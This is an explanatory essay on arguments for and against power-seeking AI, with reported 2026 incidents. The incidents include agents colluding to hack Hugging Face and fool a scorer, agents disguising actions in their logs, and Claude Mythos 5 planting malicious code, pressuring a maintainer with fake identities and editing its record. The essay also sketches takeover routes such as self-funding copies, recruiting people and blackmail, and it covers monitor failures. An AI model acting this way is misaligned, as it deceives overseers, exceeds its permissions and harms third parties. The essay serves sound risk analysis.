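Turner and Tadepalli had already replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which means roughly that changing a setting, such as the reward, can redirect the system from one outcome to several others. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never left the first room under any reward, so changing the reward could not redirect it to a treasure elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, could probably learn to fetch whichever treasure its developers rewarded.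 Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and to train systems that seek power under most settings.

This fits the ordinary observation that a system has to be fairly capable before it can find a use for power. The result still only counts settings and doesn't predict which ones developers will choose. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build misaligned systems that seek power over the world.

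### A more general version

Tarsney offers a version of the argument that assumes less about how rewards work. In this version, one position gives a system more power than another if it lets the system bring about everything the other does, and more. Survival usually meets this condition, because a running system can normally do nothing and get the same results as if it were off. Information it can get without giving anything up also meets the condition, since the system can ignore what it learns. Tarsney proves that a rational system with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful of two such positions than the other. If the extra power extends its options in every direction, the system will almost certainly choose that position and will accept some risk to reach it.

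But most real choices aren't like this. Careers in medicine and law each make possible things that the other doesn't, so we can't say which gives a person more power without knowing what they want. Tarsney proves that no goal-independent measure of power can rank all of a system's options. Near-absolute power is an exception relevant to superintelligence, because it would let a system do almost anything it could have done from any other position. The prediction that systems will seek power is therefore most reliable for those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

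### From useful to catastrophic

Usefulness alone is a long way from catastrophe. In a 2026 paper on power-seeking, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal realisation: power would make a wide range of final goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

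Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help them achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad and Gallow both object to this inference. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to make it, because that would take too much time and probably fail. Sharadin raises a related problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal don't support dangerous convergence. If anything that raises the chance of success counts as promoting a goal, then so does improving a robot's chance of fetching coffee from 99.0% to 99.1%, but few sensible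 systems would start a war for such a small gain.

Some invented numbers show what the step from the first claim to the third depends on. Suppose a supervised system values its expected results at 0.80, would value the results of taking control at 0.99, and would get 0 if it tried and failed. With a chance p of failure, the attempt is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × 0.99 > 0.80,

so the system should try if p is below about 19%. If it also counted the harm to people as a loss of 0.30, even certain success would be worth only 0.69, and it would never try. But now suppose the system cares only about the number of paperclips, and expects a million under supervision and a trillion if it takes control. It should then try even if its chance of success is only slightly better than one in a million.

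Whether a system would seek power to a catastrophic degree therefore depends mainly on how much better it could achieve its goals by taking control, and how much it cares about the people in its way. Some people argue that taking power would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent wants to avoid, so we can't say the downsides are small without assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems right for downsides like harming people or interrupting other work. But a better planner would be less likely to fail, whatever it wanted.

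### What random desires predict

Gallow tests the second claim by asking what a rational superintelligence would do if its desires were chosen at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. Over longer sequences of choices, Gallow finds that the superintelligence is biased towards keeping its desires, acting in ways that leave less to chance, and making choices that allow more choices later.

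The last of these resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it isn't the same as a desire to survive. Suppose a system can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more possible later choices, a system with random desires is more likely to play. The bias can therefore favour an option that might lead to more choices but doesn't guarantee them.

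It is also unclear whether these biases would favour getting rid of people. Other agents often give a system new choices, so it might face fewer choices in a world without people. And a bias can make an act more likely without making it probable. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

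All of this assumes that a system's desires are random, which neither side expects of real systems. Gallow's result is therefore a good answer to anyone who claims that catastrophe follows from our ignorance of a system's goals. It is less relevant to systems that people train to complete large projects, because those systems have particular goals and resources may be useful for nearly all of them.

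### Why Thorstad thinks the last claim is unproved

The informal case for catastrophic goal pursuit relies on misalignment. Thorstad accepts that developers will deploy systems that are misaligned to some degree, but that description would include a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to either give far too little weight to people losing control of their future or value something else so much that it outweighed that loss.

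In Russell's example of such a system, people ask it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which refused because the aim of a cure is to save lives and reduce suffering. In his view, a system that understands instructions this well is unlikely to make such a mistake, and no known example of a learned goal has gone nearly as wrong as this would require.

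Thorstad also has three objections to the theorem. The first is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity, since a system might avoid shutdown to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal systems would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

Second, if the problem is that "off" is only one state among many, it should be easy to solve. Thorstad imagines replacing "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states that a system can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland contained nine states in the four-state example, the best of the resulting twelve would be in Dreamland with probability 3/4. So by the same counting, most systems would go there. If defenders reply that a sensible system would treat all the Dreamland states as more or less the same, they give up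 the assumption that made "off" look unlikely.

This objection works against the counting argument but not against Russell's coffee robot example. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stay out of Dreamland and to stay switched on, however many states a diagram shows. The example depends on the robot having a goal it hasn't yet achieved, rather than on a large number of alternatives.

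Finally, knowing that a system would seek power if its values were shuffled doesn't help us much to predict what it will do with the values it has. For example, Thorstad would help an old lady across the street, but most ways of shuffling his values would make him prefer one of the many terrible things he could do to her instead. That doesn't make him lucky to prefer helping her, because his upbringing didn't set his values at random. Training isn't random either, and he thinks that even an imperfect moral education should make a superintelligence prefer being switched off to harming humanity.

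### How defenders can reply

Dung's distinction between understanding and motivation also applies to GPT-4o's answer, since a system could give that answer whether or not it cared about people. Thorstad also reports that Richard Ngo and Adam Bales worry that systems with misaligned goals may have a reason to deceive people about those goals. If so, asking systems what they would do is least informative for the misaligned ones, which matter most. But the possibility of deception shouldn't count as evidence that a particular system is hiding something, because then no good behaviour could reassure anyone.

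Carlsmith's version of the argument also relies on a weaker claim than Thorstad's third. By Thorstad's account, Carlsmith holds that it will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that *some* of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways. This doesn't require a wide range of intelligent agents to seek power. If companies built 1,000 such systems, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeking power to a catastrophic degree, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Systems with similar training wouldn't be independent, so the real probability could be much lower, but if one sought power, many others might too.

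Thorstad notes that very few people seek to rule the world, partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing. But some people have tried, and most of the others never had a realistic chance. If Tarsney is right that agents are most predictably drawn to power when they could gain near-absolute power, a system's good behaviour without that opportunity is limited evidence of what it would do if it had the chance.

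## What uncontrolled systems could do, and what they have done

A system that seeks power may fail to get it, or may get some and do only limited damage. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of each step leading to catastrophe. It considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power today, such as science, strategy or hacking. These systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. These requirements are less demanding than superintelligence, because a system could meet them and be poor at everything else.

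Carlsmith listed six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
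| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the future's potential value | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises. The first two premises also look more likely to be true now than in 2021, since companies already sell systems close to the kind they describe. If both are certain and the other probabilities stay the same, multiplying them gives about 10%.

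The third and fifth premises, both at 40%, have the most room to rise, and doubling both would quadruple the result. Carlsmith was unsure about the third because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually encounters. Companies also have reasons not to sell products that might harm their customers, and testing should expose many faults. The fifth is uncertain because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the defeat of humanity.

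### Whether the chain gives the right answer

Multiplying probabilities like this can make a danger seem less likely than it is, because many people are reluctant to put any premise above 90%. Three premises at 90% each give 73%, and ten give 35%, even if the ten are just the same three split into smaller claims.

Each premise also has to be judged as if the earlier ones had come true, which is hard to imagine. To judge the fifth, for example, you have to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has managed to stop them. A probability that seems right in today's world will probably be too low. The conclusion could also come true by a path the premises leave out, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity. Carlsmith accepted these points and suggested adding a percentage point or two for such paths.

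*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to using a list of things that must all go wrong, since one could instead list what must go right for humanity to be lastingly safe. With five such conditions, each 80% likely, the chance of safety would be only 33%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

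The opposite mistake is to use too few premises, which can make the danger look too large by hiding how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since Carlsmith had already settled on the first answer. Carlsmith also admits to talking mostly with people who worry about AI, and suspects that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for each premise gave results from about 1% to 40%. The chain of premises is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

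### How intelligence could become power

Carlsmith worries that a misaligned AI system, unlike the contamination from a nuclear meltdown, might resist the people trying to contain it, and that it might be better at planning than they are.

A system like this might have an internet connection but no body, money or legal rights. It could most easily affect computers, which run banks, power grids, factories and laboratories. It could break into some of them, or it could sell its work under a false name and use the money to rent chips for more copies of itself. If each copy earned $10 an hour and its chips cost $2 an hour, it could pay for itself and four others. This growth would stop when customers ran out, or when a bank or data centre became suspicious.

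A system that thinks faster than people would give them less time to react. Over a two-day weekend, a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person would do 480 hours of thinking, equal to twelve 40-hour working weeks. Copies of the system could also divide the work and share what they found.

To do anything physical, the system would need robots or people. It could hire people who didn't know who they were working for, or get their help through promises, false stories or blackmail. It would need only a few people, and could choose those most likely to agree. With enough technical skill and access to laboratories, it might develop weapons. It could also threaten to shut down services that people need to survive. People would be in its way if they wanted the same resources or tried to switch it off, so it could do these things without hating anyone.

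Carlsmith stresses that each of these methods has limits. Factories and data centres are hard to hide, and developing new technology takes time and experiments. A system that is excellent at hacking by today's standards may face much better defences by the time it exists. But humans could lose power without any single system taking over the world, just as chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the planet even though no one person or country rules it.

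### Losing control gradually

AI systems could also gain power without attacking anyone. Suppose a bank uses an AI to recommend which loans to approve. Its recommendations are better than the staff's, so the staff stop checking them, and eventually the bank employs nobody who could check them. Hospitals, ministries and armies might do the same for equally good reasons. If people handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, they would make about 35% of the original decisions after ten years and under 10% after 22.

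In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of the work, they would have less reason to serve people. This could happen even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

Grace makes a good point against the gradual route: the proceeds of an AI's work normally go to its owner. A company that uses AI to write advertisements, for example, keeps the money they bring in. This is reassuring as long as owners understand what their systems are doing and could manage without them. Otherwise, owners could keep all their legal power but have very little real power, like a monarch who signs whatever the chief minister puts on the desk.

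Carlsmith allows that it may eventually be right for people to share power with AI. The danger is that they will do so by accident, or because they can no longer refuse.

### Whether more intelligence would be enough

Grace doubts that intelligence brings power as reliably as these stories assume. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch water, while an ordinary person today can buy drinks from across the ocean. Most human power comes from knowledge and tools built up over generations, and clever people get only a slightly larger share of it. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann on the staff.

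This is a strong argument against fearing one system that is slightly more intelligent than a person, but a much weaker one against fearing a superintelligence that can do the work of tens of thousands of experts. Grace also guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. It would still lack money, rights, allies and people's trust. But even if we refuse to give an AI a bank account, it could use other people's accounts, as fraudsters do.

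What uncontrolled systems could achieve also depends on how much thinking they do. If a few hidden copies were plotting while millions of other systems did their jobs, the plotters might have too little thinking time to achieve much. Grace points out that people making the argument rarely specify how much of the world's thinking AI would do, or how much of that would go towards gaining power.

### The comparison with corporations

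Grace's best-known objection is that the whole argument applies equally to corporations. They pursue profit, their goals differ from most people's, and they can do things no individual could. By the same reasoning, they should have taken over the world. They do cause serious problems, but other institutions have contained these problems.

Defenders usually reply that corporations depend on people. Grace answers that the argument then has to include this difference, which seems right. Including it also makes the argument more precise, because it implies that a company becomes more dangerous as AI replaces its staff.

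Corporations have not always stayed under control. In the early nineteenth century, the East India Company ruled much of India with an army of more than 200,000 soldiers. The British government, which was stronger, took over the Company's territories in 1858. So comparing AI systems to corporations is reassuring only if something stronger than the AI systems remains to control them.

### Whether people and other AI systems could stop them

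Other AI systems might provide some of that strength. Carlsmith expects future societies to be much better at detecting and resisting bad behaviour by AI, partly because they will use AI to do it. A system trying to rob a bank would have to get past the bank's own AI. This kind of defence requires systems that are capable and trustworthy. If making a system safe also makes it slower or more expensive, the defenders start at a disadvantage. And if the best systems all had similar training, the defenders might share the attackers' faults.

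Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people with good tools in most fields, also distinguish ability from power. They expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. Organisations can limit AI with methods they already use for other software, such as restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They think controlling AI will become a large part of many people's jobs.

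Carlsmith agrees that society would respond to failures. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to build fewer reactors, and a frightening AI failure could bring product recalls, new laws or even treaties. But a warning doesn't guarantee a solution. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

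Penalising a system for lying could also hide the problem, because the system may learn to avoid only the lies developers can detect. More capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so visible failures could become rarer even if nobody has fixed the cause. This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because their plan relies on using a system's record in minor jobs to predict how it will behave in major ones.

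### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its servers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack.

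METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They already had the answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce the right data for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed just by submitting the data.

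About 7% of the records METR examined contained actions that agents had disguised. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

METR also found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group, and because they tended to help their peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks in order to get information for the others.

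METR couldn't query the main model involved, so it couldn't test how the model would have behaved under other conditions. Commenters on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, complained that OpenAI had limited the inquiry to one week of activity and could remove material from the text. One commenter quoted an agent that had identified the attack as malicious and chosen not to take part.

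### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem. Its agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data, on a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure their full ability.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The activity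 took place over about three days, and AISI stopped it within roughly an hour of discovering it.

AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led it to believe that there was no legitimate solution, but it behaved the same way in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had specifically told it not to deceive people.

AISI couldn't establish when the model understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI described the evidence so far as mixed.

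Anthropic (2026) investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it on. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers altered the record to make this clearer, it continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped by itself as soon as it identified its target as real, but it continued in most replays, so it may have stopped by chance.

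Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after generating text that correctly described the setting as simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the result applies to real situations.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

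Most of this behaviour makes sense as an attempt to finish an assigned task or score well on it. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight, though they ignored limits that any employee would have understood.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to explain in this way, because an agent that ruins its own task to help others isn't only trying to pass. Some of their projects also continued after the agents that began them had stopped running. This is the best evidence in these cases for a goal that lasts beyond one agent's task. However, the group was still trying to pass the same test, and a model that learned from human writing might help its peers without any long-term aim. To show that the agents had a lasting goal, researchers would need to find the same aim in unrelated tasks. OpenAI has said that agents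 had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so there may be a wider pattern, but METR's inquiry didn't cover it.

The agents did acquire power on a small scale, as instrumental convergence predicts. They obtained passwords, administrator rights, extra computing resources and one another's help. They seem to have valued these only as means to other ends. Their interest in Hugging Face fell when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, though many agents' runs also ended at about that time.

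Carlsmith's argument doesn't require AI to want power for its own sake. In 2021, he listed lying to people, breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access to resources and manipulating the source of reward as examples of early warnings. Agents did or attempted all of these in 2026. The incidents support the claim that such behaviour occurs, but because they caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage, they provide little evidence about whether it could grow into a catastrophe.

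The conditions were also unusual, because people had asked the agents to hack something, had usually switched off safeguards, and had sometimes set impossible tasks. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found none as serious as its four. Milder misconduct has happened outside tests. In another post, Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, to make him change his mind.

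The incidents provide mixed evidence on whether AI can help to control AI. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board before the Hugging Face attack quickly joined the attack, so the agents did little to restrain one another. Anthropic tested one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and it would have missed the worst of the four cases because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. But Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour in its tests.
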